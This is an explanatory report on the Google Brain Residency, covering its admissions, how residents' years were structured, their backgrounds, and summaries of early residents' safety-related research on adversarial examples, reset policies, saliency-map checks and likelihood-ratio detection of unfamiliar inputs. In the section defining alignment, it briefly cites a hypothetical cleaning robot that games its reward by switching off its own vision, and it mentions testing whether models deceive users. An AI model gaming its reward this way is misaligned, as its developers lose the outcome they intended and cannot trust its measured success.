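# The Google Brain Residency as a route into safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic

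## What the Google Brain Residency was

The Google Brain Residency was a one-year paid training programme in deep learning research. Its first class started in June 2016, and residents did research alongside Google's scientists. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind current language models and image recognisers. Engineers build a network of simple mathematical units in many layers, then adjust its internal numbers using large amounts of data until it produces the right outputs.

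Some residents later worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that compete with Google. Google may therefore have trained some of its rivals' safety staff without meaning to. How far that is true depends partly on what the residents knew when they arrived, because someone who already had a doctorate in machine learning got less of their training from Google than someone who had never programmed seriously.

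Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team, in 2011. The team released TensorFlow, a free software library for building neural networks, in November 2015, and during 2016 it helped replace the whole system behind Google Translate with a neural one (Dean, 2017, *The Google Brain Team*). In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

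OpenAI is almost exactly as old as the residency. A group including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had until then been a researcher at Brain, announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. It later added a commercial arm and built the GPT models and ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's stated purpose is the safety of advanced AI.

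### Why a doctorate was the usual way in

Around 2015, most professional deep learning researchers had earned a doctorate first. Practical knowledge was concentrated in a few university groups and company laboratories, and little of it was in books. The first standard textbook, by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, came out only in November 2016. Beginners had to learn how to choose a network's design, or how to tell a bad idea from a bug in the code, by working with someone who had done it before. Doctoral students had that guidance, along with several years to publish papers, which served as the field's credentials. In his review of 2016, Dean named acceptance at three conferences (ICML, NIPS and ICLR) as one important way Brain judged its own research.

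In August 2016, members of Brain answered questions from the public on Reddit, and many described their backgrounds. A blogger, iamarchisha, tallied the education details by hand in *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* and put the share with doctorates at 78%. The figure is rough because it depends on what people chose to mention. Still, it fits Dean's report that most of the team's 46 student interns that year were doctoral students.

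In June 2016, the journalist Steven Levy wrote in *How Google is Remaking Itself as a “Machine Learning First” Company* that academic programmes were not yet producing many machine learning experts, so Google had to retrain its existing employees. Levy also quoted Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington, who said that every one of his students got an offer from Google.

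Not everyone at Brain thought a doctorate was necessary. Corrado told the Reddit audience that degrees mattered less than people supposed in such a new field, and that college-level vector calculus and linear algebra, plus competence in a language such as Python, were enough to get started. Business Insider's *You don't need to have a computer science degree from Stanford* (2016) collected examples from the same session. Chris Olah, who became one of the best-known researchers on the inner workings of neural networks, had left university after a year and come to Brain as an intern. Dan Mané had majored in philosophy. But Corrado was describing only what people needed to begin. They still needed a long period of supervision before they could publish, and the residency offered to provide the first year of it.

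### Purpose and admission

Google launched the programme in October 2015. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017), co-written by the programme's manager, Leslie Phillips, described its focus as "jumpstarting a career for those interested in machine learning and deep learning research". The programme's web page for applicants gave the goal as "training and supporting the next generation of deep learning researchers". *Deep Learning and Applications in Medicine and Science* (Dean, 2017), a set of slides for a medical audience from June 2017, listed the residency alongside internships as part of training new researchers, one of five ways Brain pursued its mission. None of these statements tied the training to a later job at Google.

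The formal entry requirements were broad. Dean (2017) set them out that January in a call for applications sent to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list. Undergraduates, master's students and doctoral students could apply if they graduated before the residency began. The ideal candidate had a BS, MS or PhD in a scientific or technical subject, or equivalent practical experience. Applicants had to show that they could program, preferably in Python or C++, and that they had covered the prerequisite courses. Dean wrote that motivation and a strong interest in the field mattered most.

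By Dean's figures, Google chose the 27 members of the first class from more than 2,200 applicants, fewer than one in eighty. They began in June 2016 at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Applications for the second class opened in September 2016 and closed on 13 January 2017. Interviews started in February, offers were due by April, and the residency began in July. Google reported the size of this class as 35 in *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) and as 36 two months later in *The Google Brain Team’s Approach to Research* (Dean, 2017).

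Google renamed the programme soon afterwards because residents could now join research teams besides Brain. A Google flyer for applications closing on 8 January 2018 already advertises the "Google AI Residency". *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019) reports that the programme had grown to nearly 100 residents in nine locations by 2019. It still lasted twelve months, and this report uses "Brain Residency" for the programme under both names.

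### The course of a year

Joe Antognini joined the 2017 class and later wrote about the experience. He was one of many residents who came from another science. According to Google's *Joseph Antognini* page, he had worked in astronomy, on the dynamics of systems of a few bodies. His application started with a cover letter, followed by a phone screen and then interviews on machine learning and on programming.

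Antognini's residency began with three weeks of orientation, which included a crash course in deep learning taught by Olah. Olah was a regular member of Brain's staff, not a resident, but the two groups are easy to confuse because they sat together and published together. After orientation, the residents did a mini-project, then chose from more than a hundred pitched ideas and spent the rest of the term on research with mentors.

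The official timetable, on Google's page for applicants, was a little tighter, with two weeks of orientation and introductory classes followed by a short project to finish within a week. Meanwhile, residents found their longer projects and their mentors. They could choose a project from a prepared list or propose their own, and Google advised a mix of short and long ones. Mentors were tied to projects, so a resident could have more than one at a time and could change them as the work moved on. Google compared the year to one in a master's or doctoral programme, with residents likewise expected to read the literature, run projects and try to publish.

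Brain's scientists set their own research agendas, as Dean explained in September 2017, and residents had much of the same freedom. So a resident who wanted to study why image classifiers fail, or what happens inside them, needed a willing mentor, but the work did not have to serve a product.

Colin Raffel, who joined the 2016 class straight from a doctorate, gave a detailed first-hand account of the months after orientation in *My Year at Brain*. Raffel wrote that the residency was most accurately described as a year of a PhD spent at Brain instead of at a university. It resembled the first year, without the classes, for a newcomer to machine learning, and was more like one of the last years for someone with research experience. Raffel read papers for an hour or two each morning and wrote code to run experiments for the rest of the day, with several people acting as informal advisers.

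Brain differed from the university in its size and its abundant computing power. It had hundreds of people, so someone whose paper Raffel was reading might well sit within a few hundred feet of him. As a doctoral student, he had spent considerable time getting the most out of a single graphics processor (GPU, the chip on which researchers train neural networks). At Google he could start experiments on dozens or even hundreds of GPUs, so he could try many ideas and settings at once without having to get each one right beforehand.

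Raffel's main project for the year, for example, was a network that would discover structure in a sequence by itself, such as the way a document divides into paragraphs, sentences and words. He designed a filter that keeps or drops each entry in the input, producing a shorter sequence. A yes-or-no choice is awkward to train because the standard method relies on small adjustments, which such a choice doesn't allow. Raffel therefore derived a formula for the probability that each entry is kept, and trained on the probabilities instead.

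The filter did not work well. On a standard speech benchmark, it got about 30% of the speech sounds wrong, while the best systems of the time got about 17% wrong. Raffel wrote up the idea for a workshop anyway and then used the same mathematics for something else.

Many systems that turn one sequence into another, such as speech into text, use a mechanism called attention, which looks back over the entire input before producing each piece of output. Attention is effective but slow on long inputs, and the system cannot begin until the whole input has arrived. In Raffel's version, the system could never look further back than the last point it had attended to, so it could start producing output while the input was still arriving, and computation grew only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Raffel swapped the new mechanism in for standard attention in four codebases from other Google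 teams to see where it worked well. The work led to a paper at ICML, one of the three conferences that Brain used as a yardstick.

Meanwhile, some of Raffel's fellow residents were building a very similar model using a different method. He tested it for them on text summarisation, where it failed to beat a simple baseline. Another short paper came from a conversation with a fellow resident and an intern about an odd training technique. After the opening weeks, residents learned mostly by doing research that might fail, among people who could explain the failures.

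### What residents had studied before

The residency is often described as a scheme for people without PhDs, because it accepted people with only a bachelor's degree and Google advertised its openness. The press coverage from 2016 can be read that way. Business Insider reported that the residency looked for people with different specialties, and quoted Zak Stone, TensorFlow's product manager, saying that Google encouraged people with "non-traditional backgrounds" to apply.

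Dean and Phillips wrote in January 2017 that the first class included new graduates "with degrees ranging from BAs to Ph.Ds", in subjects from computer science and physics to biology and neuroscience, as well as people with years in industry. In Google's usage, someone with a non-traditional background could have a doctorate in another field. In the flyer for the next round of applications, Google invited people with research experience in another field, such as mathematics, physics or bioinformatics, who wanted to apply machine learning to it.

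Justin Gilmer, for example, finished a doctorate in mathematics at Rutgers University in 2015, decided against an academic career and began to teach himself to program, according to Quanta Magazine's *Google Researcher, Long Out of Math, Cracks Devilish Problem About Sets*. He was a resident by the following summer. Azalia Mirhoseini also had a doctorate, in electrical and computer engineering from Rice University, according to Stanford's *Azalia Mirhoseini* page. She was a doctoral student there before she came to Google, according to SC18's conference biography, *Azalia Mirhoseini*. Dean and Phillips marked both as residents in their list of the first class's papers.

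Jasmine Collins, at the other end of the range, told Google (2017) that she had used the residency as a year between her undergraduate degree and graduate school. Melody Guan, also in the first class, came from statistics, physics and chemistry. In a comment that Metz and Liu published, Guan said the residency had been a first exposure to both deep learning and serious programming. Julius Adebayo, whom Google (2017) interviewed that December, had master's degrees in computer science and technology policy.

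The table lists thirteen early residents whose backgrounds are described by the residents themselves or by an institution or publication.

| Resident | Class | Background on entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justin Gilmer | 2016 | PhD, mathematics | Quanta Magazine |
| Azalia Mirhoseini | 2016 | PhD, electrical and computer engineering | Stanford |
| Colin Raffel | 2016 | PhD, mostly on machine learning for music | Raffel |
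| Jasmine Collins | 2016 | Bachelor's, neuroscience and computer science | Google |
| Akosua Busia | 2016 | BS, mathematical and computational science | Dean and Phillips |
| Melody Guan | 2016 | Statistics, physics and chemistry; no doctorate | Metz and Liu |
| Kathryn Rough | 2017 | Doctorate, epidemiology | Google |
| Sam Smith | 2017 | PhD, theoretical physics; a year at a start-up | Google |
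| Jacob Buckman | 2017 | Master's, computer science | Google |
| Harini Kannan | 2017 | Bachelor's and master's, computer science | Google |
| Julius Adebayo | 2017 | Two master's degrees | Google |
| Sara Hooker | 2017 | A few years in industry; degree not stated | Google |
| Ishaan Gulrajani | 2017 | Left college; deep learning researcher in Montreal | Google |

Five of the thirteen held doctorates, but they are not a reliable sample of the classes as a whole, because Google picked several of these people to advertise the programme and others are on record because they later became well known. Google gave the number of applicants for the first class, but none of its 2017 posts about the residency breaks down the residents by degree. The share who arrived with a PhD is therefore unknown, though they were clearly more than a few exceptions.

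Degrees are also a poor guide to how much a resident had left to learn. Gulrajani had dropped out of college but had already worked as a deep learning researcher at the University of Montreal, one of the field's main centres. Rough was an epidemiologist with a doctorate who had been researching the safety of prescription drugs. When they started, Gulrajani was probably much closer to being a deep learning researcher than Rough was. Nearly all the residents lacked time at a large laboratory with its people and machines, and Google could give them that regardless of their degrees.

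### Safety work, and the routes into it

Safety research is work intended to keep AI systems from causing harm. One part of it is robustness, or whether a system still behaves properly when its inputs are unusual or hostile. The classic case is the adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that a person notices nothing but a classifier mislabels it. Buckman listed resistance to adversarial examples among his projects as a resident. Safety research also includes studying dangerous behaviour in AI systems, for instance by testing whether a model will deceive its users.

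Brain was interested in AI safety from the residency's first year. In 2016 some of its researchers wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with colleagues from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, laying out practical research problems. In his review of the year, Dean reported the paper under a heading that also covered fairness, and he counted the privacy of training data as a safety matter, so "safety" was already a broad label.

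Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because a system learns from what its designers measure, which may differ from what they want. *Concrete Problems* gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and could earn that reward by switching off its own vision.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes internally and why it gives the answers it does. Training sets the many numbers that determine the network's behaviour, but leaves no record of what each one is for. A researcher may look for units in an image network that respond to curves or fur, then trace how later layers combine them. Some residents were already interested in interpretability when they joined. Adebayo told Google that he had focused on bias, interpretability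 and privacy, aiming to guarantee that machine learning would be safe and reliable in use.

Post-training differs because it is a stage in building a product as well as a subject of research. A language model first learns to predict text in a long main training run. In post-training, developers train it further to shape how it answers, what it refuses and which rules it follows. Much of the practical work of alignment happens at this stage, but so does much work that only makes a model more useful or better at coding. Whether a job in post-training is a safety job therefore depends on what the person did there. Hardly anyone did this work in 2016, so the early residents who later took it up must have learned it after they left the programme.

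Some residents joined OpenAI or Anthropic as soon as the residency ended. Others did something else first, such as a doctorate, a regular research job at Google or a job elsewhere. The longer that interval, the harder it is to credit the residency with their later work, since a five-year doctorate or four years on Google's staff trains a researcher more thoroughly than twelve months can.

OpenAI was hiring before the first residents arrived, so members of every class could go there directly. Anthropic was founded in 2021, after the 2016, 2017 and 2018 classes had finished, so anyone from those classes who has worked there joined some time after the residency rather than directly from it.

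## 2016 to 2019: residents' research on robustness, safe learning and interpretability

Most residents did not work on safety. Google's publication page for the programme lists 43 papers and articles from 2016 and 2017. Judging by their titles, none is about adversarial examples and only two are mainly about interpretability: one on a language model whose workings people can follow, and one that visualises how a network generates handwriting. A generous count would add three more, on discouraging overconfident predictions, working out a robot's reward from demonstrations, and a visual flaw in generated images, for a total of five, or about 12%.

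The rest are mostly about network architectures, generative models (which produce new images, sounds or text), reinforcement learning and the theory of how networks train. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One of the architecture papers, which Azalia Mirhoseini co-wrote, described a very large network that uses only a few of its parts for each input. Many current language models use this design.

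Residents published quickly. The first class had submitted 21 papers by January 2017, 14 of them to the ICLR conference, according to Dean and Phillips. By July, Metz and Liu counted more than 30 published papers, including 15 at ICLR and 11 at ICML, with 18 more under review. That is more than one published paper for each of the 27 residents, though the totals include workshop papers, which usually face lighter review. Eleven of the 43 entries on Google's list are workshop papers and four are preprints.

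The list ends in 2017, so it contains little information about the later classes. Google's blog posts give only selected highlights of those classes' work, so they cannot show what share of the later residents worked on safety. Google (2018) described four research results by the 2017 class, two about safety and two about training deeper networks or training networks faster. Meckley described five projects by the 2018 class, including one about recognising unfamiliar inputs and another partly about whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

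### A checkerboard in generated images

In 2016, images generated by neural networks often had a faint checkerboard pattern, most visible in areas of strong colour. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the pattern to the way the networks enlarged images. An image generator typically starts with a small grid and enlarges it in stages. At each stage, an operation called deconvolution uses each point of the small grid to paint a square patch on a larger one. The kernel size is the width of each patch, and the stride is the distance between the starts of neighbouring patches.

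When the kernel size is not a multiple of the stride, the patches overlap unevenly. Take a single row of pixels, with a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 2. The first point paints positions 1 to 3, the next paints 3 to 5 and the one after that paints 5 to 7. Positions 3 and 5 therefore get two coats of paint, while positions 2, 4 and 6 get one. Away from the ends, the coats run 1, 2, 1, 2. In a picture the same thing happens along the rows and down the columns, and the counts multiply:

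| Coats down the column | 1 across | 2 across | 1 across | 2 across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The most heavily painted positions get twice as much paint as the lightest in one dimension, and four times as much in two. Strong colours make the unevenness easier to see because a network can produce the average colour with a constant, but has to rely more on deconvolution the further a colour is from that average.

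A network could in principle learn weights that even out the number of contributions each output pixel receives, but training did not fully achieve this. A kernel size of 4 with a stride of 2 gives every pixel in a row exactly two contributions, yet networks with those settings often learned weights that produced a milder checkerboard pattern. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah therefore recommended first enlarging the image by repeating pixels, then applying an ordinary convolution, which slides a small filter across the image.

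They tried this on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. With deconvolution in the last two layers, the images had checkerboards at two scales. With deconvolution in only the last layer, the images had checkerboards at one scale, and when every layer used the new method, the checkerboards disappeared. The checkerboards appeared even before training, when the network's weights were still random, so the architecture had to be the cause.

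Of the three, Augustus Odena was the resident, Vincent Dumoulin was an intern and Olah was on Brain's staff. Odena and Olah spotted the connection between deconvolution and the pattern, and Odena ran the experiments on adversarial networks. Olah made the visualisations and wrote most of the article, which came out in Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. Olah wrote four of the entries on Google's list with residents, including this one. Odena co-wrote two of the others, on generating images of a chosen class and on changing a model's behaviour after training, and David Ha co-wrote the handwriting article, also in Distill.

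The checkerboard article is about image quality, and counts as safety research only under a loose definition. It relates to interpretability through a late section on gradients. A gradient measures how much a network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and researchers use gradients to make pictures of what a network responds to. Computing the gradient of a convolutional layer involves a deconvolution, so gradients can have the same checkerboard pattern, with some pixels arbitrarily having much more influence on the output than their neighbours. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah suggested that this might make adversarial examples worse, but they had not tested the idea.

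Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator from 2022, still uses this remedy, enlarging its internal images by repeating pixels and then applying a convolution.

### Adversarial examples for people

Members of the next class worked directly on adversarial examples, the slightly altered pictures that classifiers mislabel. A change that fools one network often fools others with different designs or training data. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes could also fool people. Gamaleldin Elsayed did the work as a resident, and his co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers who first drew attention to adversarial examples.

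Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as a mistake when it differed from the label that people had given the original photograph, and they allowed changes that a viewer could notice. No picture could count as an adversarial example for people if the term meant any picture that a machine labels differently from a person, or if the change had to be invisible.

Attackers normally calculate the change from the internal numbers of the network they want to fool, which nobody can do with a brain. The researchers therefore attacked ten image classifiers at once, expecting that a change which fooled all ten would be more likely to work on people. In front of each classifier they put a layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They then searched for the altered picture X′ that made the classifiers most confident in a chosen wrong answer:

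minimise −log P(wrong answer | X′), with the largest change to any pixel equal to ε

In the main experiment, ε was 32 on a pixel brightness scale of 0 to 255. A person could see a change of that size but, given plenty of time, would still recognise the object.

Thirty-eight people took part. In each session they pressed one of two buttons to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. A cross appeared on the screen, followed by a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions) and then ten patterns of random noise for 20 milliseconds each. With such short exposures, people make mistakes even on normal photographs, so a small extra effect is easier to detect. The brain also has little time to re-examine the picture, which makes its processing more like that of an image classifier, where information passes through the layers once in one direction.

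To check whether the altered pictures were harder to recognise simply because noise degraded them, the researchers flipped the changes upside down before adding them to some of the photographs. A flipped change has almost the same statistics but no longer lines up with the object. It altered the answers of two classifiers outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures, while attacks using the unflipped changes succeeded against them 57% to 89% of the time.

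People were much harder to fool, but most did worse on the adversarial pictures than on either kind of comparison picture. Some took part in more than one group.

| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than on normal pictures | Less accurate than on flipped changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

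The average difference between the adversarial and flipped pictures was significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the drop in human accuracy in this experiment at about 10%.

Another condition gave better evidence that the changes carried specific information. Participants saw a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, but had to answer cat or dog. Both answers were wrong, so loss of image quality could not favour either. The researchers had altered each picture towards one of the two answers, using a slightly larger ε of 40, and participants chose that answer more often than chance in all three groups.

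The same pictures generally did not fool people who had longer to look. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations. The brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may make people robust, in which case engineers could try to copy them. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable to other changes to the pictures, which an attack designed on simple classifiers would never find.

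Later results give some support to the second explanation. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to resist attacks and found that small image changes designed with these networks strongly disrupted what people saw. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, a group that included most of the 2018 team, extended the work to subtler changes.

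Researchers still disagree about whether these count as true adversarial examples for people. Attackers can alter almost any photograph to fool a network, but *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that nobody has found a comparably general way to fool people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), however, reports that common attacks on CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny photographs, often fool people too. This suggests that a person would also make some of the errors that researchers count against their classifiers.

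### Learning to undo an action

The other safety result that Google highlighted from the 2017 class was about robots that learn by trial and error. These robots sometimes do things they cannot reverse, such as breaking a glass or driving off a ledge, and someone then has to put everything back before learning can continue. Even when nothing breaks, a person often has to return the robot and its objects to their starting positions between attempts.

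In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained the robot to do this itself. Benjamin Eysenbach was the resident, and his co-authors included Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Brain and Berkeley. Their system learns two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. The forward policy tries to do the task, while the reset policy tries to return everything to its starting state and is rewarded for getting close to it.

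The reset policy also acts as a check on the forward policy. As it learns, it builds up an estimate, written Q, of how much reward it could still collect after any given action *a* in any given state *s*. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Q is roughly the probability that the robot will be able to get back. Before the forward policy takes an action, the system applies a simple test:

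take action *a* in state *s* only if Q_reset(*s*, *a*) > Q_min

If the estimate is too low, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues called an early abort. Actions that were too risky at first become acceptable once the reset policy has learned to recover from them. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the system requests a manual or "hard" reset.

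An estimate of this kind is least reliable in situations the robot has never encountered, which is also where mistakes are most likely. The system therefore trained 20 estimates from different random starting points. A cautious version aborted if any of the 20 fell below the threshold, and a bolder version aborted only if all 20 did. In a small grid world, the cautious version failed to solve the task when the threshold was high, because it did not explore. In the larger simulations, the choice between versions made little difference, but with only one estimate the system failed to learn to push a puck to a target and still needed many hard resets.

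Raising the threshold in the grid world from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In the puck task, where the robot could knock the puck out of reach, their method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many hard resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly. Raising the threshold on this task cut hard resets by 33% with almost the same reward.

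The benefit was larger for the "cheetah", a simulated running robot on top of a cliff. It needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and ended with a substantially higher reward. With ordinary training, the cheetah wasted much of its practice time at the bottom of the cliff, waiting to be put back.

The reset policy sometimes made a hard task learnable. In one experiment, the robot had to put a peg into a small hole and got a reward only when it succeeded, which almost never happens by chance. A robot that practised only insertion never learned the task. Eysenbach and colleagues instead started with the peg in the hole and made its removal the forward task, so that insertion became the reset. At first the system aborted the removal while the peg was still close to the hole. As the robot got better at putting the peg back, the system let the peg move further away, so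 the task became harder at about the rate the robot improved.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that the system can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. This is a serious limit for a safety method. It is tolerable when the failure is a puck on the floor, but not when an accident must not happen even once. The method also treated all hard resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counted the same as a misplaced block. All the experiments were in simulation, where the computer has exact data on whether everything is back in place. A real robot has to estimate this from noisy sensors.

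Learning without manual resets has since become its own research topic in robotics, and one standard approach is to alternate between a forward policy and a reset policy.

### Testing explanations of image classifiers

Julius Adebayo joined the 2017 class as a sceptic about deep learning, and told Google that he was assessing how well methods for explaining neural networks performed. The resulting paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), includes a note that the work took place during the residency. The second author, Justin Gilmer, was in the 2016 class, whose residency had ended more than a year before the paper appeared. The other authors included Goodfellow and Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Brain.

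A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. If a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, people tend to trust both. But the map may be highlighting the bird's outline only because outlines stand out. An edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that doesn't use the classifier at all, produces very similar pictures.

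Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer back to the first, and drew a new saliency map after each step. If the map explains the network's behaviour, it should change a great deal as the weights are replaced. They ran this test on Inception v3, a widely used photo classifier, and on smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits and clothing.

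In their other test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new images the network does no better than guessing, because the labels have nothing to do with the pictures. If a map looks the same for this network and for a properly trained one, it cannot be explaining how images relate to labels. The paper gives a medical example: if an explanation stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to scans at random, a doctor could not have learned anything from it about the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

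| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score | Passed |
| GradCAM | Combines the patterns found by the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the score | Passed |
| Guided BackProp | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided BackProp | Failed |
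| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients while fading the image in from a blank one, then multiplies by the image | Mixed |

Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same map however much of the network the researchers had randomised. The mixed results from integrated gradients were more deceptive, because the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had become random, and measures of visual similarity stayed high. But the map no longer showed which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. When the researchers ranked the pixels with their signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

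These maps still looked right because they were made by multiplying the gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. The digit's shape therefore shows up in the map even if the gradients are pure noise.

To see why some saliency maps resemble edge detectors, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer of small filters, each covering a three-by-three patch of pixels. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's nearby units are active. Neighbouring pixels in a uniform part of the image have the same pattern of active units and so the same gradient, but at an edge both change. The edges therefore show up in the map even though the filter is random and untrained.

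The tests can rule a method out, but they cannot prove that an explanation is correct, since a map could change with the network and still mislead. Adebayo and colleagues presented them as a check to run before using a method. They also allowed that a map that ignores what the network has learned might still contain information about its architecture. But a convincing map of that kind is worse than no map for anyone trying to find out whether a model is relying on the wrong evidence.

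The finding is now part of the standard case against trusting saliency maps because of how they look. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) cites it as a turning point in how researchers assess these methods, but notes that the numerical measures and the visual impression sometimes disagreed. Researchers still use the randomisation test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to maps from HiT, an image classifier with built-in explanations, and the maps changed substantially as the weights were randomised.

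### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Adebayo's tests compared a trained network with a deliberately damaged one. A project by the 2018 class used a similar comparison to detect inputs that a model has not been trained to handle. A classifier can only assign inputs to the categories it was trained on, and it may place a new kind of input in one of them with high confidence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had listed this as a research problem in 2016.

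*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) takes its main example from medicine. A classifier that identifies bacteria from fragments of DNA could help diagnose infections, but biologists keep discovering new bacteria, and estimates suggest that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria. A useful classifier therefore has to recognise when a fragment comes from bacteria outside its training data. The conference version lists Jie Ren and Emily Fertig as residents, and Peter Liu, Joshua Dillon and Balaji Lakshminarayanan as mentors.

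A generative model trained on familiar data learns how probable any given input is, but using low probability to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. Ren and colleagues trained a model on pictures of clothing and then tested it on handwritten digits. The model gave the digits a higher probability than the clothes.

They traced the failure to the background. The model scores an image pixel by pixel, and black background pixels are so easy to predict that each one barely lowers the image's probability. Pictures of digits contain more black than pictures of clothes, so they score higher overall. DNA has a similar problem. The combined share of G and C among its four letters (A, C, G and T) varies from 16.5% to 75% between bacteria, so a fragment could score highly just because of its mix of letters, without containing any of the patterns that distinguish the known bacteria.

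Their solution treats each input *x* as a background part *x*_B and a meaningful part *x*_S, and assumes for simplicity that the two are independent. The probability of the whole is then the product of the two:

p(*x*) = p(*x*_B) × p(*x*_S)

Nobody has to separate the parts by hand. Ren and colleagues trained a second model, p₀, on damaged copies of the same data, in which they had replaced some of the pixels or letters at random, usually between 10% and 20%. The damage destroys the meaningful patterns but leaves the general background statistics mostly intact. The score for a new input is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

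LLR(*x*) = log [p(*x*) / p₀(*x*)] ≈ log p(*x*_S) − log p₀(*x*_S)

Both models predict the background about equally well, so the background terms cancel, and the score measures how much better the normal model predicts the meaningful part. A high score means the input contains patterns from the training data, and a score near zero suggests it is unfamiliar.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen familiar input higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

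| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Probability alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Bacteria discovered before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

On the two image tests, probability alone did far worse than guessing, and the ratio almost reversed the result. The ratio also helped on bacteria, but much less. Ren and colleagues built the bacteria test from fragments 250 letters long, with 10 known classes of bacteria and 60 new ones for the final evaluation. The new bacteria are often close relatives of the known ones, which makes them harder to tell apart than digits and clothes. The method did better on more distant relatives. The best competing method, an adjusted version of an existing detector called ODIN, reached 0.697.

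At 0.755, the method was still not good enough for medicine, and Ren and Lakshminarayanan wrote in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models* (2019) that it was not yet accurate enough to deploy. In their summary on the NeurIPS page for *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), the reviewers noted that ensembles, which combine several separately trained models, did slightly better than the method when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. They asked for that result to be included in the final paper.

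Many researchers had treated the ratio as a fix for a puzzling failure, but Zhang and Wischik (2022) argued in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the failure was never a paradox. They reasoned that whether an input is unfamiliar depends on what else it might be, so a detector needs to compare two distributions, and a ratio is the principled way to do that.

The idea is still used in a somewhat different form. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies a likelihood ratio to each pixel to find which parts of a picture are unfamiliar. It estimates the ratio directly, without modelling either probability on its own. For training, it uses a substitute set of unfamiliar examples, whereas Ren and colleagues used damaged copies of the familiar data.

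## 2017 to 2022: where residents went when the year ended

The first class finished in July 2017. Luke Metz and Yun Liu, two former residents who wrote about the year on Google's blog, still worked for Google, Metz as a research associate and Liu as a software engineer. They wrote that many of their classmates were also staying, as full-time employees at Brain, and that others were starting doctorates at universities including Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Toronto. They did not mention anyone who had left for another company, but Google was unlikely to advertise such departures on its own blog.

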